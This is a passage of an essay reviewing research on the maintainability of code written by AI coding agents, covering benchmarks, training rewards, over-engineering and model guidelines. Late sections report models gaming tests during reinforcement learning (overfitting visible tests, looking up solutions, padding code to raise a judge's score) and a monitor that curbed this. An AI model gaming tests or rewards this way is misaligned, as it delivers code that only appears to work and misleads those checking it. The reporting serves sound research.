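| | Quality | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Planning | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
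| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Quality | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Planning | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

The quality prompt lowered erosion by 34% to 58% and verbosity by 28% to 36%. (The paper's abstract gives the improvement as up to a third, which is about right for verbosity but understates the drop in erosion.) With that prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote programs with less erosion than the average human project. The programs still generally got worse from one checkpoint to the next, and the only exception was GPT-5.4 with the quality prompt.

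Both prompts led the agents to write much tidier code, but the agents got no better at extending it. Neither prompt raised the share of checkpoints that passed all tests, and with GPT-5.5 both lowered it considerably. One possible reason is that both prompts discouraged unusual defensive checks, while some hidden tests cover bad input, but nobody has tested that explanation.

Newer models have improved the scores only slightly. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra now has the best score for passing all tests, 16.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol has the best for new requirements alone, 32.1%. Erosion was 0.56 in GPT-6 Astra's top-scoring run and 0.47 for Claude Fable 5.1, both still above the human average. Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at very high effort, but the very-high-effort run cost four times as much and passed slightly fewer checkpoints.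 The leaderboard has no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### The same task on human code and on agent code

SlopCodeBench can't show how much harm the inherited code does, because the later checkpoints may be harder and no person attempted them. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a method called CodeThread, which keeps the later task the same and varies who wrote the code it builds on.

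The researchers began with 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks of real bug reports and feature requests. For each task, they deleted the code inside the functions involved but left the names and parameters. An agent then rewrote the missing code from a description. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the tests for existing behaviour and did not already solve the task. The same model then attempted the task twice, once on the agent's version and once on the human developers' original.

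The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, when the model worked on agent-written code instead of human-written code. It includes only tasks for which all four models produced a usable first version.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
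| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agent-written code was the worse starting point in 12 of the 16 combinations. The largest drop, 13.1 points, was on SWE-Bench Pro, where tasks tend to involve longer changes across several files. Some of the other figures are based on very few tasks. FeatBench had only 16, so GPT-5's 12.5-point drop there is a difference of two tasks.

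Refactoring tasks had the largest average drop, at 8.2 points, and bug fixes the smallest, at 4.1. That makes sense if refactoring depends more on the existing code. But the refactoring average covers only 70 tasks, and results varied widely between models. GLM 4.7 lost 15.7 points on refactoring, while GPT-5 gained 2.9.

### What explained the drop

To find the cause, Patel and colleagues looked at the 454 cases in which a model solved the task on only one version of the code. The model succeeded on the human-written version in 64% of these cases and on the agent-written version in the other 36%. Each model made only one attempt per version, so many of these differences are probably due to luck.

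The standard measures of complexity and length in the inherited code did not predict which version would succeed. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an earlier account of the same experiment, reported that agents' code increased complexity and verbosity more than human code did. Even if that is right, the extra complexity doesn't seem to be why later tasks failed.

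Changes to how the code handled invalid input or errors did predict failure. When the agent's first version contained such a change, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. In a TypeScript project, for example, the agent gave a menu option a "disabled" property that the human version lacked, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The existing tests evidently didn't cover this. In the follow-on task, the agent gave the same property to a new option, and all nine tests failed.

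These changes explain only part of the drop. Patel and colleagues had a language model examine 262 tasks that failed on the agent's code but succeeded on the human code. It traced 54 of them (20.6%) to a behaviour change the agent had introduced. Most of the others failed for unknown reasons.

An extra check on input isn't necessarily bad code. It caused trouble in these tasks because the follow-on tests expected the behaviour of the human version. Callers elsewhere in a project can rely on existing behaviour in the same way, so the problem is real, but if a project had begun with the agent's version, its callers and tests might have been written to expect different behaviour. Models may also have seen some of the human code in training, which would make it easier for them to work with.

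### Three changes in a row

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent makes all three changes in order, each on top of its own earlier work. In a separate run, it makes the second and third changes starting from the developers' code. The task, model and hidden tests are the same in both runs, so the difference in success measures the effect of the inherited code.

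Five systems, including Claude Code, each ran with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, producing 1,996 pairs of results. On average, agents' solve rate on new tasks was 5.6 points lower when they started from their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. At the first change, where both runs start from identical code, the gap was 1.8 points in the opposite direction, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the later loss.

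The researchers then separated the cases in which the agent's earlier work still passed all earlier tests from those in which it didn't.

| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs | New task solved and all earlier tests passed, from developers' code | The same, from agent's code | Difference in points | Difference for the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 | −5.6 |
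| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and new task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

In two-thirds of cases, the agent started from code that already failed earlier tests. It almost never repaired the failures, and they also made the new task harder. In one project, an agent had to write a function that reads a patch (a description of changes to files) from a string of text. The developers had treated the string like an open file. The agent split it into lines, which removed the line endings, and failed the hidden tests. When the next task involved reading strings in another part of the program, the agent copied its faulty method and failed again. It solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

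The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all earlier tests and the agent hadn't already solved the next task by accident. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' technical debt consists mainly of failures they leave behind rather than code that is harder to work on.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. The +2.7 in the last row is the difference in success rates when the earlier tests must also keep passing, and its margin of error rules out a loss of more than half a point. The headline loss of 5.6 points measures success on the new task alone. On that measure, the difference here was −1.1, with a range from −3.8 to +1.6, so a loss of three points is still possible. Selecting the cases in which the agent had got its earlier work right also selected easier ones, as the success rates on the developers' code show.

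### Untidy structure or broken behaviour

CodeThread also used only agent-written code that passed the existing tests, but later tasks usually went worse when they built on that code. SWE-Maintain found no measurable loss under what looks like the same condition. Part of the explanation is that the two results are close. CodeThread's average drop of 4.1 points for bug fixes is just outside the range consistent with SWE-Maintain's result for the new task alone.

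The changes also differed in size. In CodeThread's SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the first step involved rewriting 5.5 functions on average. In SWE-Maintain, the developers' typical change was 17 lines in one file, and half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of code. A small change gives an agent fewer chances to alter behaviour that no test covers. The models differed too, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

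I think the main problem for later changes that these experiments detected was broken behaviour, if that includes behaviour the tests miss. In CodeThread, it was the only property of the inherited code that predicted failure. In SWE-Maintain, none of the six properties the researchers measured, including the size and complexity of the agent's change, predicted when its earlier work would hinder the next task. SlopCodeBench's results also fit, since erosion barely predicted success at the next checkpoint, and many of GPT-5.5's failures came from earlier requirements.

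Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested the effect of messy code alone by making a clean and a messy version of each of six projects, with the same architecture and behaviour in both. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. Its success rate didn't change. On the clean versions, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which largely determine the price) and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube and has an interest in promoting clean code, so their finding that it had no effect on success is more credible.

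These results don't show that design is unimportant, because the studies mostly measured functions by their length, their number of branches and how often code repeats. Trivedi and Schmitt deliberately kept the architecture the same. None of the experiments compared a system where one part owns the delivery address with a system where three parts do.

A poor design can also break the software's behaviour. One SWE-Maintain task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has some names that the library used. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole module, while the agent changed only the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one, so the tests did not reveal that the agent's fix was too narrow. Later code from the project's history used the missing names elsewhere in the module, and 8 of 10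 tests then failed on the agent's version. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agent because the developers had written that later code to suit their own version.

Shared ownership of the delivery address could fail in the same way. The address form works and every test passes, but months later somebody adds a feature that assumes the order's address is always current. In a count of test failures, this would appear as broken behaviour, although a design decision caused it. Sequences of three changes are too short to catch many such failures, and even SlopCodeBench stops at eight checkpoints.

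SWE-Maintain probably exaggerates how much an agent's earlier failures affect later tasks. Its tests were hidden, so an agent couldn't see that its earlier work had failed them. In a project where the agent can run the tests for earlier features, it could repair such failures before the next task.

### When people make the later changes

In all three experiments, an agent did the later work, but in most projects people do most of it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made about 88% of the later commits that modified agent-written code. People may have trouble with different things than agents do. For example, an agent can read a 240-line function in a moment, while a person has to keep its branches in mind.

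The best controlled evidence on how people fare when they extend AI-assisted code predates coding agents. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment run in late 2024 with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Other developers, who were new to the code, then extended the results without AI. The experiment found no significant difference between the AI-assisted code and the rest in how long this took or in the quality of the resulting code. But a developer working with an assistant in 2024 still made many of the design decisions that an agent now makes alone.

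*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested people who had worked with agents and then had to extend the code themselves. They did better than people who had worked without an agent, but only because their initial code was more accurate. Among people whose initial code was equally accurate, those who had used an agent did worse. They also understood their code less well, though they understood it better when the agent had written simpler code. So untidy structure may hinder people more than it hinders agents.

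Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of accepted code in 182 open-source projects for about a year. Overall, developers and agents changed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones. But corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, were 46% more frequent in the agent-written code. This fits the finding that broken behaviour is the main problem, but doesn't prove it, because teams may give agents different kinds of work.

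Joshi's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability*, compared 321,986 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a project) from agents and people, and followed the code for up to two months after it was merged. Code that agents had modified was more likely to contain code smells, and developers returned to it more often, but its maintainability scores changed over time in much the same way as those of human code. The finding about return visits seems to conflict with the similar overall rates that Xia and Miller found, but Joshi counted visits to regions of code over a shorter period, while Xia and Miller counted changes to individual lines.

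The choice of agent also matters. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Projects reversed Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and changes by Devin, another coding agent, about 1.3 times as often as people's. Reversal rates for the other three agents were indistinguishable from those for people. A reversal is a crude sign of a bad change, since a team may keep a poor design for years because too much other code depends on it.

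## Why agents take the shortest path

The agent that fixed one function of the scheduling library rather than the whole module took the short path. Developers who work with agents describe similar behaviour, and three have written about it in enough detail to show what happened when they asked for something better.

### Three developers' accounts

*Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent* (Doernenburg, 2026), published on Martin Fowler's site, describes adding GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether a project's automated builds have succeeded. CCMenu could already get this information from GitHub, a similar service. A request to either service can include a token, a piece of text that identifies the user, but requests for public information don't need one. In the programming language Swift, the type `String` means the text must be present, and `String?`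 means it may be missing.

The agent wrote a set of functions for GitLab requests and declared the token as `String` in all of them. This was wrong, but the code compiled because the shared function they called accepted requests with or without a token. Doernenburg then asked for a screen that lists public projects. The new code passed a token that might be missing, and the compiler rejected it. He pasted the error message into Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.5. The agent changed the call to `apiToken ?? ""`, which supplies an empty string when the token is missing.

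The program now compiled and more or less worked. But an empty string now meant "no token", although Swift already has a way to express that, and every other call to these functions needed the same addition. The proper fix was to add one question mark to the function's declaration. The agent's choice was understandable, because the compiler's message identified the call as the place that needed a definite value, and Doernenburg had sent the agent nothing else. He later repeated the project with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5, which wrote better code, though he still would not call it high quality.

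A researcher at the University of Alberta spent two weeks using coding agents, mostly Claude Opus 4.5, to build a Python program that analyses code in a special-purpose language. According to *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, the agent used text patterns to decide whether a word was a variable, a theorem or a definition. When the patterns failed, it added rules, such as treating any word of fewer than three characters as a variable. When the researcher told it to look for the root cause of a bug, it could often name one, but then replied that fixing it would be a lot of work and chose the simplest fix further downstream. Once the researcher outlined a better approach, the agent implemented it efficiently.

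The third account, *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, comes from a developer on John D. Cook's blog who uses GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 on its Ultra setting produced a good object design that matched the subject matter when it was told to look hard at a difficult design problem. It went much worse when the task was to simplify existing code. In one session, the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, and the developer then needed four hours to get it to shorten them. Some simplification tasks failed completely.

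The same developer found that agents commonly write two or three times as much code as necessary. So a path is short when it changes little of the existing structure, even though it can take more lines than the alternative. In Doernenburg's case, too, the agent's fix had to be repeated at every call, while the better fix took a single character.

### Does not, or cannot

An agent may take the shortest path because it does not look for a better design unless someone asks, or because it cannot find one. Asking would fix the first problem but not the second. The three accounts contain examples of both.

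The closest thing to a test is the benchmark in *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026). It contains 100 large refactorings that human developers made in open-source projects, changing 92 files on average. Agents received the code from before each refactoring, along with either a detailed description of the change, averaging 1,921 characters, or a description averaging 38 characters that named only an area to improve.

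A solution scored zero if it caused a major regression in the project's tests. Otherwise its score was the share of about 81 automatic checks that it satisfied. Some checks looked for code patterns that the human developers had introduced, and most looked for old patterns that should have disappeared. GPT-5.2 scored highest throughout:

| What GPT-5.2 received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Detailed description | 69.6% |
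| Area to improve | 7.9% |
| Area to improve, with a plan written first | 15.1% |
| Area to improve, with the best of several plans chosen for it | 20.6% |

For the last row, GPT-5.2 wrote several plans, and another model that had seen the detailed description picked the one closest to it.

GPT-5.2 could therefore carry out most of a large restructuring once someone had decided what it should be. Without a detailed description, writing a plan nearly doubled its score, so part of the problem was its default behaviour. But planning closed only about an eighth of the gap to the score it reached with the description, and choosing among plans closed about a fifth. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not benefit from choosing among plans. It scored 10.7% with one plan and 10.1% with the best of several.

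Inability explains only part of the remaining gap. The checks measure agreement with one group of developers' choices, and a different refactoring might be just as good. A skilled person given 38 characters would also miss many of the checks, though no people took the test. But Thillen and colleagues read a sample of the solutions and found some that were poor by any standard. One agent added a compatibility layer to avoid updating hundreds of import statements, and others fixated on a detail such as a misspelt class name.

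Planning may also help partly because it gives the model more computation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques for improving generated code with a simpler method: generating several answers and keeping the one that an automatic ranking placed first. With the same number of model calls, this simpler method matched or beat planning in nearly every comparison. Asking for quality in a single call barely changed the code's complexity. These results agree only partly with the Kalah study and SlopCodeBench, where asking for better design changed the code's structure but did not solve the problem in either case.

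A prompt can also help for reasons unrelated to design. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), agents wrote out a chain of causes for a bug before fixing it. This helped every agent and did not make their changes to existing code larger. But in about half of the 100 successful repairs the researchers checked, the chain contained no cause near the fault. Much of the benefit came from agents producing a fix at all. In one set-up, Qwen3.5 produced 282 fixes instead of 110.

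### What the request leaves out

The request for the address form doesn't include next year's plan to let customers split an order between two addresses, so an agent working only from the request has no reason to prefer a design that would make the split easy. If missing information is one reason agents take the shortest path, telling them about the system's structure or the expected changes should improve their designs.

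The evidence supports telling agents what structure the code should have. *CodeTaste*'s detailed descriptions made a large difference, and *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work by Bogner and colleagues in which models wrote tightly coupled code when they had no explicit guidance on architecture. None of these studies directly tested whether telling agents about expected changes also helps, which would mean giving one agent the next two feature requests in advance and withholding them from another.

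What the request leaves out can't be the whole explanation, because agents also rush to edit code when asked for something else. In *RepoProbe*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models about the architecture of real projects, using open-ended GitHub discussions instead of bug reports. The models often proposed code changes when the question called for an explanation of the existing design, which the researchers call edit bias.

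### What the agent has in view

An agent with no memory of the project can't reuse a function that it hasn't read in the current session, so it is likely to duplicate code. Doernenburg's agent wrote new code to build web addresses in several places, although CCMenu already had functions for that, and its versions lacked an option that developers needed for testing. The developer on Cook's blog also found similar helper functions in different modules.

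A limited view should also lead agents to the wrong file. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, checked this using the records of 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. All 19 agents failed the same 55 tasks. Twelve of these needed changes to only one file and at most ten lines, and the benchmark's human annotators had estimated each would take less than an hour.

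In all 12 failures, the best-performing agent found the file that the developers had changed, and in ten it edited that file. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to architectural judgement. Usually the agent had treated a symptom in one part of the program when the cause was in another.

One of the bugs was in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution Mac screens, matplotlib doubles a chart's resolution for display and keeps the original value separately. When a user saved a chart, matplotlib stored the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again each time the user saved and reopened the chart, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers' three-line fix restored the original value before saving. The agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files of display code.

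Here the agent had the relevant file in view and still worked on the wrong part of the program. Its change was also bigger than the correct one, so avoiding a larger change can't explain the choice. Not all ten cases involve a fix that is too narrow. In one, the agent's change was broader than the developers'. In another, the developers redesigned the feature instead of making the fix that the bug report suggested, and an outsider could hardly have guessed that they would.

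Other researchers have found the same kind of failure. *OmniCode* (2026) has a category for fixes made in the wrong layer, and *PAGENT* (2025) reports that older agents, including one running GPT-4o, made local fixes without understanding how components interact.

The best agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data ran Claude Opus 4.5, and newer agents do much better on this benchmark. Kadam reports that the leading system had reached 97% by September 2026. That leaves 15 tasks unsolved, so it must have solved at least 40 of the 55. Architectural judgement may not have improved as much. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February because models had increasingly been exposed to its contents.

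Agents that read more before editing tend to succeed more often. Across the 19 agents, those that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer (−0.78). But stronger models also tend to read first, so these correlations don't show that making a given agent read more would help it. The evidence supports an agent's limited view of the codebase as a cause of duplication, but only weakly as a cause of fixes in the wrong place. These studies didn't test whether memory of earlier sessions would help.

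### The cost and risk of restructuring

Adding a branch to an existing function takes one edit. Moving responsibility for the delivery address to another part of the system means changing all the code that uses it, and any of those changes can break something. If agents avoid restructuring for this reason, we would expect them to restructure more when it takes few edits and is unlikely to break anything.

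Restructuring code is risky for agents. In *CodeTaste*, even with detailed descriptions, GPT-5.2 avoided a major regression in only 76% of tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 43%. Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole project, while GPT-5.2 made individual edits and cost more ($5.17 per task, compared with $3.46). When agents planned first, three of the five models made changes two to three times as large. The share of solutions without a regression then fell for some models, by as much as 23 percentage points, but not for GPT-5.2.

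None of this shows that the risk influences what an agent chooses. The Alberta researcher's agent gave the amount of work as its reason, but a model's explanation of its own choice may not describe what produced it. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the agents they examined closely hardly varied their approach with the size of the task. Claude 3 Opus began editing at once on every task, whether the right fix was small or large, and Claude Sonnet 4, in another agent program, consistently waited nine or ten steps before editing. That looks more like a fixed habit than a case-by-case judgement about work or risk. Risk could still explain the habit if training favoured small edits because they failed less often.

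### Instructions to keep changes small

Companies and developers often tell agents to change only what the task needs. An agent that follows such an instruction will leave the ownership of an address unchanged even when it should change. If these instructions were the main cause, removing them would make agents restructure more.

No experiment here isolates such an instruction, so its effect is still conjecture. In *CodeTaste*, the task was to improve part of the code, and agents still tended to make minimal changes unless they had to plan. However, most of the agents ran in commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex, whose built-in instructions may also have encouraged small changes.

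Built-in instructions in general seem to be losing influence. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared two agent programs, one with about 350 characters of instructions and the other with 5,602. Switching from the first program to the second raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by about 20 percentage points but Claude Sonnet 4's by only 4. The programs also differed in their tools, so not all of the gain comes from the instructions.

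### Habits learned from common examples

Language models learn to write code largely by predicting existing code, and much everyday programming consists of small repairs made under time pressure. The Alberta researcher suspects that models learn to patch code this way by default. The code they learn from also tends to leave out the reasons for a good design.

The examples in benchmarks are small. According to *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), 86% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified change only one file. Agents' own restructuring is often small too. Horikawa and colleagues found that 26.1% of agents' commits explicitly aimed at refactoring, but the two most frequent operations were renaming a variable and changing its type. This is consistent with a learned habit but doesn't prove it, since an agent could make small changes for any of the other reasons.

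Better evidence comes from changing the training examples. *Beyond Correctness* (Vasilevski, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a strong language model to judge architecture. One version of the judge estimated how much a task required understanding its codebase, and another rated how well a solution followed the codebase's conventions. The researchers used these ratings to select 3,360 examples for further training of three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

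The trained models' solutions followed architectural conventions better, and they solved up to 27.2% of SWE-bench Verified, which was up to 256% better than training on unfiltered examples. The choice of examples therefore matters, at least for small models that perform poorly to begin with. The results don't show that ordinary training data causes the strongest models to take the shortest path. Also, a language model judged the architectural quality.

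### What training rewards

After learning from examples, coding models usually go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such methods, finds that systems for generating code from a description all base their reward on whether the code works.

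*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how the team produces these tasks. It takes a change that developers accepted into a GitHub project and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The model then attempts the fix, and its reward depends on whether the tests pass. What the developers wanted may also depend on conversations and conventions that appear in neither the task nor the tests.

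Under such a reward, an address form that writes straight into the orders table scores the same as one that checks with the warehouse, unless a test covers the warehouse. A preference for small changes could still arise if larger ones break tests more often, as they did for some models in *CodeTaste*. This mechanism is plausible, but none of these studies examines whether it happens during training.

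*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a flaw that ordinary tests miss. The task was to create one function to print all of a program's warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line but sent the remaining lines directly to the place where warnings currently go. The output is correct today, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place and the rest to the old one.

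Researchers have shown more directly that models learn to exploit tests. In 30% of attempts during the Qwen Team's training runs, the model fitted its code too closely to the tests it could see, and these attempts succeeded less often than average. It looked up an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% overall. The team then added a monitor that reduced the reward for such behaviour. On three benchmarks, the average share of attempts that passed by a monitored shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

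This is strong evidence that rewards affect how a model gets tests to pass. But the monitor checked for cheating, which is different from hasty design. Hidden tests don't fully separate the two either. *SpecBench* (2026) measures gaming as the difference between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests, but *EvilGenie* (2025) found solutions that gamed the visible tests and still passed the hidden ones.

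If agents take the shortest path partly because their training rewards ignore structure, then rewarding quality should help. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) tested this by training one model with a reward that included automatic measures of code quality and another with a reward that left them out. Experts who did not know which model wrote which answer preferred the first model's code, which was correct at least as often. This is the best evidence here that training rewards are a cause, although the measures came from a general industry list and did not cover how a whole system fits together.

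Some companies already train this way. Cognition, which makes the Devin agent, argues that rewards based only on tests give models no incentive to write good code. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained the model with written criteria for code quality and approach alongside tests. It describes the training as small in scale and gives no measurement of its effect on quality.

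Models can exploit a reward for quality too. Kadam's review of 628 studies includes cases where models trained to satisfy a single automatic measure of quality wrote trivial code. The Qwen Team found that when a model judged web pages from their code and screenshots, the model in training wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. This stopped when the judge interacted with the pages instead.

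*FrontierCode* tries to cover more of what makes a change acceptable. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria, which include tests, design and the project's conventions. The criteria also penalise changes to unrelated files and unnecessary refactoring, so a model can't score well by restructuring everything. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare, which makes such criteria hard to produce in the numbers that training needs.

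## When the short path is right and what the agent should say about it

The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's criteria penalised unnecessary refactoring as well as poor design. That makes sense, because the smallest change is often the best one.

### The case for the smallest change

Developers who design for future needs mostly have to guess what those needs will be. Suppose the shop uses one carrier, and the agent that adds address changes also builds a general interface for many carriers in case the shop takes on a second. The shop may never do so. If it does, the new carrier may deliver to pick-up points instead of homes, and someone will have to rework the interface anyway. Programmers warn against building for such guesses with the slogan "you aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI.

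Unused structure also adds work. Everyone who works on the delivery code has to read the interface, discover that only one carrier uses it, and keep it working.

A small change is also easier to review and undo. A developer can read ten new lines in a few minutes and delete them just as quickly. If the agent moves address handling to another program, she has to check all the code that uses an address, and other work may soon depend on the move, making it harder to undo. Large restructurings broke existing behaviour in many of the CodeTaste runs.

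The short path is right only if the small change works. A form that writes straight into the orders table can cause a parcel to go to the customer's old address today, even if the shop's needs never change. Avoiding premature design is not a reason to accept that bug.

### When the sound version pays for itself

Suppose a quick change takes 2 hours and a sound one takes 5, and each later change takes 1 hour more on the quick version. The table leaves out the work a later change needs on either version.

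| Later changes | Quick version, total hours | Sound version, total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |

The two versions cost the same after three later changes, so the sound one pays only if there are more than three.

Nobody knows in advance how many changes will come later, so the developer has to weigh each possible number by its likelihood. If she estimates a 40% chance of six changes and a 60% chance of none, the sound version saves an average of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 hours later but takes 3 more hours now. The quick version is the better choice, even though she would regret it if the six changes came.

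She can also wait and restructure only when the first later change arrives. If restructuring would take 4 hours, the expected time for waiting is 4 hours multiplied by the chance that a change comes. Building the sound version now would add 3 hours, so waiting is better unless that chance is above 75%. If restructuring later would take 12 hours, perhaps because the shop has a year of orders in the old format, the threshold drops to 25%. The case for the short path is therefore weakest for decisions that take the most work to reverse.

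Coding agents may reduce both the extra time the sound version takes and the time it saves later, so they don't always favor the same choice. An agent may need only a few more minutes to write the sound version, so most of the three extra hours would be the reviewer's time. In SlopCodeBench, the prompt for cleaner code raised the cost per checkpoint by about 11% to 25%. But the extra hour on each later change may also shrink if an agent makes that change, since cleaner code did not help agents at the next checkpoint.

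### When the agent builds too much

Over-engineering means adding structure that neither the request nor any likely later change needs. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) includes it in a classification of 547 failures that users of AI coding tools reported on GitHub. The paper calls it "unwarranted abstraction", the over-engineering of trivial tasks with unnecessary design. In its example, an agent working on a deployment script (which puts a new version of a program into service) generated outdated wrapper code instead of cleanly updating the existing code.

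The category called architectural degradation covers both unwarranted abstraction and necessary code with a badly flawed structure. It accounts for 25 of the 547 incidents, compared with 134 for destructive operations such as deleting files. Over-engineering may still be common, because the researchers were looking for failures that did harm during ordinary use, and few people would report an unnecessary class as one.

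A more detailed example comes from *SOTA Models Should Learn to KISS (Fable 5 Experiment)*, a blog post by Kilo, which makes an AI coding tool. The post describes a small web application with one page that lists products and another for adding them. To save work, the application kept a copy of the list for 60 seconds, so a new product might not appear immediately. The author asked Claude Fable 5 to find and fix the problem.

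Fable 5 labeled the stored list "products" and made the application discard anything with that label whenever someone added a product. The author had expected one line that discards the stored copy of that page. Kilo accepts the fix as valid but considers it more than such a small application needed, because labels are useful mainly when many pages show the same data.

This is a mild case at most. The two fixes differ by little more than the label itself. If the home page later shows products too, a developer can give its request the same label. With the simpler fix, the developer would have to remember to add another line to the code that adds products. The label takes a few extra seconds to add and could save that time at the first later change. The author's other complaint, that Fable 5 did not explain why this application needed labels, is more convincing. Fable 5 would have done better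 to recommend the one-line fix and mention that labels are useful when several pages use the data.

The author also warns against generalising from one trial. But Kilo quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "have a tendency to overengineer" by adding extra files, needless abstractions and flexibility nobody requested. So telling an agent to think further ahead can make a design worse.

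### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. One reason for the change, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, and says that care includes doing work people can rely on. By that standard, an agent that hasn't checked whether the warehouse keeps its own copy of an address should tell the developer so.

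The new text also warns against two opposite mistakes, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. Building the bare address form would be the first mistake, and silently moving all addresses to the accounts program would be the second.

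The earlier 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a more concrete rule. The model works within a scope it shares with the user, and if "a broader scope would substantially improve results", it should notify the user and seek approval. It should also favour approaches that are easy to reverse. Mowshowitz compared the 2026 text with an older version and found them similar in philosophy and practice, although OpenAI has moved the rule on side effects to a level that users can override. The Spec is a statement of aims, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's caution that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

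Anthropic's counterpart is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's rules of action. Anthropic gives developers more specific advice about code. In 2025, it published a sample prompt for its Claude 4 models requesting a solution that works for all valid inputs. The prompt includes the sentence "Tests are there to verify correctness, not to define the solution" and instructs the model to say so if the task is infeasible or a test is wrong.

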